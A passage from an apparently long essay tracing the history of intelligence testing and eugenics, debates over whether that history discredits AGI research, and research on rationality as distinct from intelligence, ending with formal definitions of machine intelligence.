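Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907, a year before Goddard brought Binet's test to the United States, so eugenicists did not need intelligence tests to persuade legislators. But officials later used test results as evidence against particular people. When Virginia wanted to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck, its case included Stanford-Binet results that put her mental age at nine and her mother's at just under eight. Buck's daughter was still a baby, and the evidence about her included a social worker's remark that she did not look quite normal. The Supreme Court approved the operation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws.

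Historians disagree about whether intelligence tests contributed to the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to the stricter laws, and the psychologist Leon Kamin made a similar case in *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974). In 1983, Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the congressional records and found little sign that the tests had influenced the law. The Act does not mention intelligence tests, and test results came up once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, where they drew only criticism. Herrnstein was a prominent defender of testing, but the historian Franz Samelson, who was not, had also found the evidence weak.

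The timing supports the sceptics, because Congress had already passed national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. Counting mentions of the tests could still understate their influence. The House immigration committee had a eugenics adviser, Harry Laughlin, who argued that recent immigrants were biologically inferior, and the army test results made that belief look scientific. The tests probably made the law more respectable, though it would probably have passed without them.

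Brigham retracted his conclusions in 1930. He had combined several army tests into one scale, and he now accepted that the tests did not all measure the same thing and that adding up their scores made no sense. He also accused his profession of a "naming fallacy", in which psychologists infer a mental faculty from a test score because of the test's name.

### Burt, *The Bell Curve* and two statements by psychologists

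Cyril Burt, an influential British psychologist, studied identical twins who had grown up apart. If their IQs are similar, shared genes are a likely reason. Burt reported a correlation of 0.771 for 21 pairs in 1955 and the same figure for 53 pairs in 1966, which is very unlikely with real data. Kamin drew attention to such repetitions in the early 1970s, after Burt's death. In 1976 the journalist Oliver Gillie publicly accused Burt of fraud and reported that he could not trace two of his co-authors. Leslie Hearnshaw, Burt's official biographer, agreed in 1979 that Burt had invented data. Robert Joynson and Ronald Fletcher later argued that carelessness could explain much of the evidence against him.

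The affair discredits Burt's figures but does not settle the question he was studying. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.7 from an independent study of separated twins in Minnesota. But a high correlation among twins would not explain a difference between groups. If a gardener sows the same mixed seed in rich soil and in poor soil, genes can explain most of the differences in height within each bed, while the soil explains the whole difference in average height between the beds.

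That distinction was central to the dispute over *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that intelligence increasingly determines Americans' social class. They also wrote that genes and environment were both likely to contribute to racial differences in IQ, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Mainstream scientists now regard the genetic explanation of those differences as discredited.

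On 13 December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* published "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson had drafted in response to the book's critics. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign, and 52 did. The statement defined intelligence as a very general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It also said that genetics could be involved in the gaps between racial groups.

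In 1996, an American Psychological Association task force led by Ulric Neisser published *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*. The task force found that test scores predict school grades, with a correlation of about 0.5, and that obvious flaws in test construction did not explain the gap in scores between Black and white Americans. But it found no direct support for a genetic explanation and said that nobody knew the cause.

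Defenders of testing still rely on part of this. Lubinski (2025) describes valid indicators of future learning and work as "predictively unbiased" even though they show demographic differences, meaning that people with the same score go on to perform about equally well regardless of group. A test can meet this standard while one group scores lower on average because its schools are worse, and an employer who relies on the test will then hire fewer people from that group. Lubinski accepts that fairness remains a constant concern for this reason.

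### The 1994 definition in AI research

The 1994 statement entered the debate about AI in 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They argued that the language model GPT-4 showed early signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, report that an early version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from the statement. They say that when they told Bubeck's team about the statement's context and contents, the team removed the citation and the definition. Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, publicly noted on 12 April 2023 that the paper built on Gottfredson's definition.

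Bender and Hanna treat the borrowing as evidence that AGI research inherits race science. They quote the statement's claims that genes matter more than environment for IQ differences among individuals and that IQ changes little after childhood, and describe both as claims about racial hierarchy. Neither quotation mentions race, although other parts of the statement do. Bender and Hanna also describe *The Bell Curve* as attributing racial differences mostly to genes, which is stronger than the book's wording.

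The definition is a list of abilities, and someone could accept it while rejecting the rest of the statement, since whether GPT-4 can plan does not depend on who drew up the list. Removing the definition also created a problem. Bender and Hanna complain that the revised paper has no well-sourced account of what general intelligence consists of, and without one, readers cannot judge whether its tasks cover the construct.

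### Whether the origin of a concept discredits it

Bender and Hanna call the project of identifying general intelligence "inherently racist and ableist to its core", and argue that this makes it foolish to pursue AGI. Critics usually reply that this is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Galton also introduced correlation, and the eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics. Scientists who reject eugenics use those methods every day, including to find bias in tests.

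The same reply applies to Pasquinelli, who traces today's neural networks to the Perceptron, a 1950s program by Frank Rosenblatt. Pasquinelli says that Rosenblatt, who had trained as a psychologist, used the program to automate statistical methods he had learned from mental testing. Pasquinelli concludes that class, gender and racial bias is an intrinsic feature of AI. But people can use a method without sharing the purposes of those who used it earlier. If a model discriminates against some job applicants, the cause is more likely to be its training data or the way an employer uses it than the history of its methods.

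Origins matter when they still affect the evidence. If Burt's twin studies had been the only reason to think that IQ is heritable, the discovery that he invented data would have removed that reason. A critic who argues from the tests' origins has to show that the testers' prejudices still influence the questions, the scoring or the data. This is easy for some early tests, as the Crisco question shows. It is harder for the positive correlations behind g, which many independent researchers have found, including with tests that nobody designed to correlate.

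To show that the history of intelligence testing counts against AI evaluation, a critic would need to identify a benchmark that measures models inaccurately because of something borrowed from eugenics. Bender and Hanna do not identify one. They also assert that general intelligence cannot be measured, but the past abuse of intelligence tests is not evidence for that.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a different claim, about motives. In a 2024 article, they argue that the values behind the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the movement's prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says in its summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the result is systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power. Gebru and Torres trace a line from early eugenicists, who wanted to control breeding, to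 transhumanists, who want to enhance people with technology. There are real links between the two movements. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) is critical of AGI research, but it names Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating that research as more uniform than it is. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected more strongly in 2023 that Gebru and Torres's theory resembles a conspiracy theory and lumps together movements with incompatible beliefs. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about motives, their argument bears mainly on who should build AGI and who would benefit, since a company with bad motives can still measure a model's reasoning accurately.

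### Intelligence as a ranking of worth

Cave argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone courageous, for example, describes how they behave and praises them for it. He traces how powerful people used praise of intelligence to justify ruling over others, from Aristotle to the European empires. He does not argue that this history refutes the science of intelligence, and he takes no position on whether general intelligence exists.

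Cave thinks this still influences AI research. His main example is a 2014 article by Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which described everything civilization has to offer as a product of human intelligence. Psychologists who study intelligence claim less for it. Cave quotes one of them, Ian Deary, as saying that the tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, altruism and many other things people value. He also cites a 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members consider brilliance essential. This finding is a correlation between fields, and Cave only hypothesizes that talk about AI and intelligence helps keep people out of the technology industry.

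The history is also less uniform than Cave's account suggests. He writes that Brigham developed the SAT, the American college admissions test, to keep elite universities mostly white. But in the 1930s Harvard's president, James Conant, adopted it to find scholarship students outside the private schools that usually supplied Harvard. More recently, David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that began screening all its second-graders for gifted classes instead of waiting for teachers and parents to refer them. Although the district did not lower its standards, the share of poor, Black and Hispanic children in the classes rose considerably, because the tests identified children whom teachers and parents had overlooked.

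Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the idea of a thick concept to definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives less weight to other kinds of work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that includes physical skill, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Evidence about what a machine can do does not settle which definition to use, because the definitions reflect different views of what is worth building.

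This argument is sound, but it does not show that intelligence is impossible to measure. Health is also a thick concept, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, and doctors still measure blood pressure. These critics do not ask researchers to give up the concept of intelligence. Cave calls that suggestion "quixotic", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat value judgements as legitimate choices that people should make openly and democratically. An evaluator can answer much of this objection by explaining why a benchmark includes some tasks and leaves out others.

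When evaluators rank language models, the risk is to people who are then compared with the models, since a low score does a model no injustice. Pasquinelli objects to a 2023 study in which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, compared ChatGPT with 15-year-olds on its international school tests. He fears that schools and employers will start to value people by whether software can do what they do. The study does not show that this has happened, but a school could misuse the results this way even if the test were perfectly accurate.

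Cave also suggests that people fear superintelligent machines because Western thinkers have long taught that the more intelligent should rule. He adds that affluent white men may worry most because that teaching has justified their own position. This might explain why some people readily believe in the danger, but whether it is real depends on what such machines could do and what they would be trying to achieve.

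### Mistaking a score for a thing

Goddard treated a low score as a permanent condition. Readers of the army report took an average mental age of 13 as a fact about adult minds, although it largely resulted from Terman's standard. Brigham added up unrelated tests and thought he had measured one quantity. All of them gave a number more meaning than the evidence supported, and Brigham's retraction shows that a psychologist could recognize the error without rejecting testing. A critic who uses this history as an objection has to identify the particular inference that goes too far. For example, it may be reasonable to use a score to choose which children get extra lessons, but not to conclude from it that lessons cannot help them.

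This argument applies to machines more directly than the other arguments from history, because it does not depend on anyone's motives or on how people treat one another. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, and another scores 60 in both. Both average 60 if the two subjects count equally. The first model's average rises to 70 if mathematics counts double and falls to 50 if planning does, while the second's stays at 60. We cannot tell from the scores alone which model is "more intelligent", because the answer depends on the weights.

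Forecasts often need such a ranking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if different intelligences can be ranked along a single line. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related objection to the search for a counterpart of g in AI systems. Factor analysis cannot establish that the systems' scores have a common cause, just as it cannot for people's scores.

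A researcher can avoid the error by treating an overall score only as a convenient summary. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a researcher who does this is not inventing a hidden cause, but they note that someone still has to decide what the summary includes. One framework they discuss was meant to provide a common language for comparing systems, yet it left out physical tasks without explanation.

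### Whether rationality has a cleaner record

Judgements about who is rational have excluded people for much longer than intelligence tests have. Aristotle held that a person who lacks reason is "a slave by nature", and, as Cave recounts, that men generally have reason to a greater degree than women. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill withheld his principle of freedom from "backward" societies because he thought free discussion could not yet improve them. Many American state constitutions have barred "idiots" and "insane persons" from voting. If a history of exclusion discredits a concept, it discredits rationality at least as much as intelligence.

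Gebru and Torres do not exempt rationality from their criticism either. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page lists "Rationalist ideology" among the seven movements their acronym covers. The term refers to a largely online community that tries to reason better and worries about advanced AI. The tests psychologists use to study reasoning errors are separate from that movement, so the criticism does not carry over to them.

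Rationality tests have a cleaner record than intelligence tests in one respect: no army has ranked its recruits by them, and no court has ordered a sterilization because of them. But governments have never used rationality tests on a large scale, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. A court that used a "rationality quotient" to decide who may manage their own money could repeat Goddard's mistake, especially if poverty or unfamiliar wording lowered the scores.

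Evaluating machines for instrumental rationality also involves a choice of values. A machine that efficiently turned the world into paperclips could score very well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that defining intelligence as instrumental rationality favours machines that serve their designers' aims and cannot question those aims. They would also count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. That ability might let a machine refuse a harmful order, but designers would then have to decide whose judgement of a worthwhile goal to build into the test.

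## Rationality as a trait separate from intelligence in people

People who do well on intelligence tests still make predictable mistakes about probability, evidence and choice. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced many of these mistakes to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in some situations. Stanovich and West used these mistakes to argue that rationality should be tested separately from intelligence, and in 2016 they published a prototype test with Maggie Toplak. Later research gives some support to the distinction, but the two traits overlap more than Stanovich's earlier work suggested.

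### What IQ tests leave out

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argue that IQ tests leave out important kinds of thinking, such as judging an argument on its merits even when one dislikes its conclusion. Other critics often complain that the tests ignore empathy, motivation or social skills. Stanovich and West argue that these critics concede too much, because their complaint implies that the tests cover everything about thinking.

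But scores on different cognitive tests tend to correlate, so IQ scores could still predict performance on problems that IQ tests leave out. Stanovich and West accept this, so their case depends on the size of the correlations. For tasks involving probability or scientific reasoning, they report correlations with intelligence of roughly 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variance in each task. *Heuristics and biases* (2014) cites a range of 0.20 to 0.45 from their work, which puts the share at 20% or less.

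### A virus test and a baseball bat

Suppose a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for the virus detects every infection, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of uninfected people. A doctor tests someone at random, and the result is positive. How likely is this person to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95%, and the right answer is about 2%. If the doctor tested 1,000 people, the one infected person would test positive, and so would about 50 of the 999 healthy ones. Only 1 of the 51 people with positive results would have the virus. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

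(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02

People who answer 95% have confused the 95% probability that a healthy person tests negative with the probability that someone who tests positive is ill. To work out the second probability, they also need the base rate, which is how common the virus is.

In the other problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. If the ball costs x pence, then x + (x + 100) = 110, so x is 5.

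The bat-and-ball problem is the best-known question in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Researchers have since given the test to language models. In another of its problems, people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets. The right answer is five minutes, though 100 is tempting. Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

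Stanovich and West use the two problems to illustrate different causes of error. Someone who has never learned about base rates will probably get the virus problem wrong however long they think about it. The bat problem needs only simple arithmetic, so a Harvard student who gets it wrong probably did not check the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the Cognitive Reflection Test measures a habit of checking one's first answer. In 2011 Toplak, West and Stanovich found that it predicted performance on a wide range of judgement problems better than tests of cognitive ability did. But its questions are also maths problems, and in 2020 Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel compared them with ordinary maths problems, only some of which had a tempting wrong answer. The problems without one predicted people's reasoning and choices just as well, provided they were good maths problems. A low score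 may therefore reflect weak mathematics more than a failure to stop and think. The test is also so well known that, by some estimates, around half of research participants have seen it before.

### Stanovich's three-part model of the mind

Many psychologists divide thinking into two types, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Stanovich splits deliberate thinking again, which gives his model three parts:

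- The autonomous mind produces automatic responses, such as "10 pence".
- The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back an automatic response and work out an alternative. It is closely related to fluid intelligence.
- The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking habits. It affects whether they question their first answer at all.

In this model, IQ tests mainly measure the algorithmic mind. The examiner tells people to concentrate, and the questions are obviously hard, so people don't have to notice for themselves that they need to think. A pensioner reading a letter about a fraudulent investment gets no such warning. Someone could therefore reason very well in an exam but rarely make the effort at home. Psychologists distinguish between maximal performance, how well people do when they know they should try their best, and typical performance, how they do the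 rest of the time.

Rational thinking also requires knowledge, which Stanovich calls "mindware". Scattered Thoughts, a blog with detailed notes on the 2016 book, explains how knowledge and effort interact in the model. A person who knows nothing about base rates cannot solve the virus problem by trying harder. A person who half remembers them has to notice that they matter and make the effort to use them. A statistician may see immediately that 95% is far too high, without first having to resist a wrong answer.

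Some evidence supports this last case. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and colleagues in which people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the right answer intuitively. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that someone stopped to reflect.

If ability and reflection are separate, some people should have a lot of one and little of the other. In 1993 Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. One of his examples was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores. In it, 44% said they believed in astrology and 51% in biorhythms, the theory that fixed cycles starting at birth govern a person's good and bad days.

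The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that Stanovich risked calling people irrational because they disagreed with him. Stanovich replied that he was judging how people arrive at their beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. That standard is reasonable, but a survey of beliefs does not meet it, because it does not record how the members came to hold their beliefs.

### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

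Stanovich, West and Toplak presented their test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Stanovich told Visser (2016), in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*, that they were not trying to make a better intelligence test. They chose the content by asking what cognitive scientists and philosophers count as rational thinking, without considering how it relates to intelligence. The full test takes up to three hours and has 20 subtests:

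| What the subtests cover | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and scientific reasoning | 2 | Taking account of base rates |
| Resisting a tempting answer | 4 | Problems like the bat and ball |
| Avoiding bias in judgements and choices | 6 | Choosing consistently when the wording changes |
| Practical knowledge | 4 | Knowing how common various risks are |
| Unfounded or harmful beliefs | 4 | Rejecting superstitions and conspiracy theories |

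Some subtests have right answers, although the probability questions accept any answer of roughly the right size. In others, the scorer compares several answers from the same person. To measure overconfidence, for example, the scorer subtracts the percentage of questions someone got right from their average confidence. A person who was 80% confident on average and got 65% right was overconfident by 15 points. In the framing subtest, people see two versions of the same choice at different times and score well if they answer both the same way.

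The four subtests on unfounded or harmful beliefs are questionnaires, so people could fake their answers. Stanovich told Visser that nobody can fake the other 16, and that leaving out the four questionnaires barely changes the results. The CART also includes four other questionnaires about thinking dispositions, such as open-mindedness, but these do not count towards the total.

According to Scattered Thoughts, the researchers gave the full test to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. They also gave 372 university students a shorter version, which, as *Associations among the Subtests* describes, has 11 of the 20 subtests and takes most people less than two hours. The total score on the full test had a reliability of 0.86, measured by how closely the subtests agreed with one another. The individual subtests had a median reliability of 0.73, and four were below 0.60.

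Despite the book's title, the CART does not yet produce a rationality quotient comparable to an IQ. Psychologists know that someone with an IQ of 120 scored higher than about 90% of people because they have tested large, representative samples. Stanovich described the CART to Visser as a proof of concept that still lacked such norms.

A more serious objection is that the CART may measure maximal rather than typical performance. Scattered Thoughts points out that anyone who has studied statistics can see what many of the questions are testing. Such a person may apply Bayes' theorem correctly on the test but never think of it when they get a real medical result. The objection is weaker for the framing subtest, where people do not see the two versions together. But where it applies, the CART measures what people can do when prompted. IQ tests already do that, which was Stanovich's main reason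 for wanting a separate test.

### How closely the scores follow intelligence

Total scores on the CART correlated at 0.695 with a short test of cognitive ability made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist, so the two scores shared 48% of their variance. Ritchie (2017), a psychologist who reviewed the book, thought the result badly weakened the claim that intelligence tests miss something.

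The figure is much higher than the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich and West had reported, but both can be right. A score on one task reflects luck and skills specific to that task, and these partly cancel out when a researcher adds up many tasks. If all 20 subtests counted equally, a reliability of 0.86 would mean that they correlated with one another at about 0.235 on average. If *a* is the average correlation between a subtest and cognitive ability, the correlation for the total is:

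20*a* / √(20 + 380 × 0.235) ≈ 1.91*a*

Here 380 is the number of ordered pairs among the 20 subtests (20 × 19). An average correlation of only 0.36 therefore produces a correlation of 0.695 for the total. Intelligence predicts how someone will do across 20 subtests fairly well, even though it is a poor guide to whether they will get one particular problem right. The higher figure matters more for anyone who wants to give people a single rationality score.

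The short version of the CART correlated with ability at only 0.50. One likely reason is that the test-takers were university students, who differ less in ability than the general public.

The evidence that rationality is separate from intelligence is stronger for some biases than for others. Stanovich and West describe myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own side, as almost independent of intelligence among university students. In one of their experiments, American participants read about a German car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles, and about 78% thought the United States should ban it. When the dangerous car was a Ford, about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Participants with higher SAT scores were just as biased as those with lower scores.

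Intelligence also makes little difference to several classic effects when each person sees only one version of a problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's Linda problem, people read a description of a woman who sounds like a feminist activist. They tend to rate "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people see both statements, the more intelligent ones notice the mistake more often. But when one group rates the first statement and another group rates the second, nobody can compare the two, and the more intelligent participants show the effect about as much as the others.

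This is good evidence for Stanovich and West, because real life is usually more like the second design. A patient hears that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% death rate, but rarely hears both. The second design best separates rationality from intelligence, but researchers cannot use it to score an individual's rationality, because each person sees only one version. They can only check whether the gap between the two groups is smaller among more intelligent people, and they need a large sample to detect a modest difference.

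Burgoyne and colleagues used factor analysis to study the overlap between rationality and intelligence. They gave ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. They compared the general factor behind the ability tests with a factor behind the rationality tests, because measurement errors affect factors less than they affect single scores.

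The rationality and intelligence factors correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variance. When Burgoyne and colleagues forced the correlation to be 1, the model fitted the data significantly worse. Even after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence, the rationality tests still shared variance with one another. Both results support the view that rationality is at least partly distinct from intelligence.

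But the rationality factor was narrow, and Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly measured reasoning about probability. The Linda-type problems had a loading of 0.86 and a task about stereotypes and base rates had one of 0.57, but the third test's loading was only 0.33. In one of that test's problems, people see cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and choose two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They should pick A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but many pick the 4. Participants solved fewer than one of the ten problems on average, so the test did little to distinguish them.

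Burgoyne and colleagues left the fourth test, which consisted of problems like the virus problem, out of the factor because people who did better on the other tests did worse on this one. They suggest that some of the questions were confusing because they did not state the false-positive rate clearly. The scoring may also have contributed. In one problem the correct answer was 67%. People who ignored the base rate would answer 99.5%, an error of 32.5 points, while someone who guessed 50% would be off by only 17. It made sense to drop such a test, but the correlation of 0.54 applies only to the three tests that correlated positively with one another.

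Other researchers have studied decision-making competence, a closely related construct that covers skills such as resisting framing effects and judging one's own confidence. In *General mental ability and decision-making competence*, Blacksmith, Behrend and colleagues (2019) concluded that it was distinct from general mental ability in theory but "empirically redundant" with it, which weakens the case for using both tests.

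*Decision-making competence* (2020) argues, by contrast, that the tests may also reflect motivation, emotional control and experience. A 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues supports this. Scores on their battery of tests correlated at 0.61 with a test of fluid intelligence, but people with low scores reported more bad life outcomes even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

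### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

The disagreement is partly about measurement error. Spearman's correction for this error divides the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which can raise the correlation considerably.

In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, the task about stereotypes and base rates correlated at 0.33 with Raven's matrices, a well-known test of fluid intelligence in which people complete visual patterns. The reliability of the base-rate task was only 0.46, and that of the matrices was 0.81. The corrected correlation is:

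0.33 / √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.33 / 0.61 ≈ 0.54

With tests this unreliable, even two identical traits would correlate at only about 0.61, so the observed 0.33 is more than half the highest value one could expect. Correcting for the unreliability raises the shared variance from 11% to 29%.

The correlation depends on which ability test the researcher uses. The same base-rate task correlated at 0.20 with a test of finding the odd one out among five groups of letters, which had a reliability of 0.88. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.31. A corrected correlation with a single ability test is therefore a rough estimate, and a correlation with a factor based on ten ability tests is more trustworthy.

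Studies of students also underestimate the correlation because students are a selected group. If their intelligence scores were only two-thirds as spread out as the public's, a correlation of 0.35 among students would correspond to about 0.49 in the whole population, before any correction for unreliable tests. Stanovich and West mention both corrections and say the corrected correlations would still leave room for large differences between a person's intelligence and rationality.

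Measurement error also affects the argument from life outcomes. When researchers control for intelligence using an imperfect test, they remove only part of its influence. If decision-making scores still predict debt or unemployment afterwards, they may partly reflect intelligence that the intelligence test missed. To rule this out, researchers would need several good ability tests.

But unreliable tests cannot explain all the low correlations. In 2015 Predrag Teovanović and colleagues gave 243 undergraduates new tests of seven biases, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), overconfidence and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it). Six of the seven tests had reliabilities above 0.70, but their correlations with intelligence were below 0.25. Correcting a correlation of 0.25 for a reliability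 of 0.70 in both the bias test and the intelligence test raises it only to about 0.36.

### Whether rationality is one trait

Teovanović and colleagues also found that the biases barely correlated with one another, with coefficients again below 0.25. Someone who resisted anchoring was not much more likely than average to resist the sunk-cost effect. They concluded that a single rationality factor was implausible.

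This is a problem for the idea that rationality is a separate trait. The biases in their study were largely independent of intelligence, but also of each other, so they look like several traits rather than one. In the CART and in the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, the tasks did yield a common factor or total score, but it overlapped considerably with intelligence. The evidence that rationality is separate from intelligence comes mostly from different tests than the evidence that it is a single trait.

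Lazar Stankov, one of Teovanović's co-authors, argued in *Overemphasized “g”* (2017) that rationality tests should meet the same standards as intelligence tests, which means they should be reliable and correlate well with one another. The CART's 20 subtests correlate moderately well. Their first principal component accounted for 30.7% of the variance. That figure would be about 5% if the subtests were unrelated, and it is usually 40–60% for intelligence tests.

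Studies since 2022 have not settled whether rationality is separate from intelligence. In 2022 Nikola Erceg and colleagues found a weak rationality factor, but numeracy and actively open-minded thinking explained most of it. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views and to change one's mind. Stanovich and his critics can both claim some support from the result, because ability tests already measure something close to numeracy but not open-mindedness.

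The same is true of an earlier study, *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues, 2016), in which 250 people attempted seven judgement problems of the kind Stanovich uses. People did better if they had higher reasoning ability, were generally less confident in their answers, and required more certainty before committing themselves. Burgoyne and colleagues report that these three characteristics together explained why the tasks correlated. On this account, rationality is not a separate ability, but two of the three characteristics are thinking habits that IQ tests do not measure.

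*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), a recent statement of Stanovich's position, treats intelligence as one component of rational thinking and dispositions as another, which makes rationality the broader construct. Rationality defined this way will always correlate with intelligence, because intelligence is part of it.

Some of the newer evidence is weak. *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (2024) reports that fluid intelligence and an understanding of probability were not associated with better resistance to a common heuristic error. But the researchers recorded only whether each person made at least one such error, which about 59% did. Someone who erred once therefore got the same score as someone who got everything wrong.

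Better tests would help. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in 41 biases and found that some biases still lacked a reliable measure. It leaves open whether there is one factor or several. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (2015) notes that researchers developed the tasks independently and in very different formats. Two tasks that involve the same kind of reasoning may fail to correlate because one requires a percentage and the other a choice.

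### Whether overlapping scores can measure different traits

Stanovich thinks it is a mistake to demand a single factor. He asked Visser to imagine that safety researchers had found several skills that reduce car accidents, such as braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road. All of them would be part of driving skill, whether or not people who braked well also cornered well. If the skills were highly correlated, examiners could save time by testing fewer of them, but "driving skill" would still mean the same thing. He argues that rational thinking likewise includes whatever skills the normative models require.

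Stanovich is right that we cannot learn what a word means from correlations. But accidents provide an independent check on which driving skills matter and how much, and the CART has no equivalent. A normative model can show that ignoring base rates is an error, but not whether it is worse than believing in conspiracy theories, and a total score has to give each some weight. His argument therefore supports testing the separate skills more than adding them up, and he himself advises caution in interpreting the total.

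He also answers critics who point to the correlation between rationality and intelligence by comparing rationality to reading comprehension, which correlates with IQ at about 0.6 to 0.7. Teachers still find it useful to identify intelligent children who read badly. If rationality and intelligence both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.54, about 32% of people with above-average intelligence will be below average in rationality. At a correlation of 0.695 the share is about a quarter, and with no correlation it would be half. Many of these people would be only slightly below average, but intelligent people who reason poorly should not be rare.

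However, the same calculation applies to abilities that nobody separates from intelligence. Vocabulary and arithmetic typically correlate at 0.5 or 0.6, and psychologists include both in IQ tests. CHC theory already places several partly separate abilities below g, and a defender of intelligence testing could add rational thinking to the list. Stanovich would object to calling it a kind of intelligence. He thinks that using the term for every valuable mental skill only increases the prestige of IQ, and that rationality will get more attention if it keeps its own name. This part of the dispute is about how to use words, so correlations cannot resolve it.

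Training could help show whether rationality and intelligence differ in practice. Coaching can spoil an IQ test, because learning the answers to a vocabulary test does not make anyone more intelligent. Stanovich argues that much of the CART is different, since a person who learns to look for base rates has become more rational. The book reports that students in later years of university score higher than those in earlier years, which fits his view, but weaker students may have dropped out. Researchers could test his view by teaching base rates to a randomly chosen group and checking months later, without warning, how its members interpret a medical result. If their judgement improved but their IQ scores did not, that would be stronger evidence for two traits than a low correlation.

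## Definitions and tests of intelligence for AI systems

To give an AI system a single intelligence score, an evaluator has to choose a set of tasks, a way of scoring each task and a weight for each score. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the most common version as a weighted average, which multiplies the system's expected result on each task by the task's weight and adds up the products. Researchers have made very different choices. Some include every task that a computer could simulate, some want tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, and some take their tasks from human intelligence tests.

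### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns $1 for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

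Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all such environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe, including environments that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
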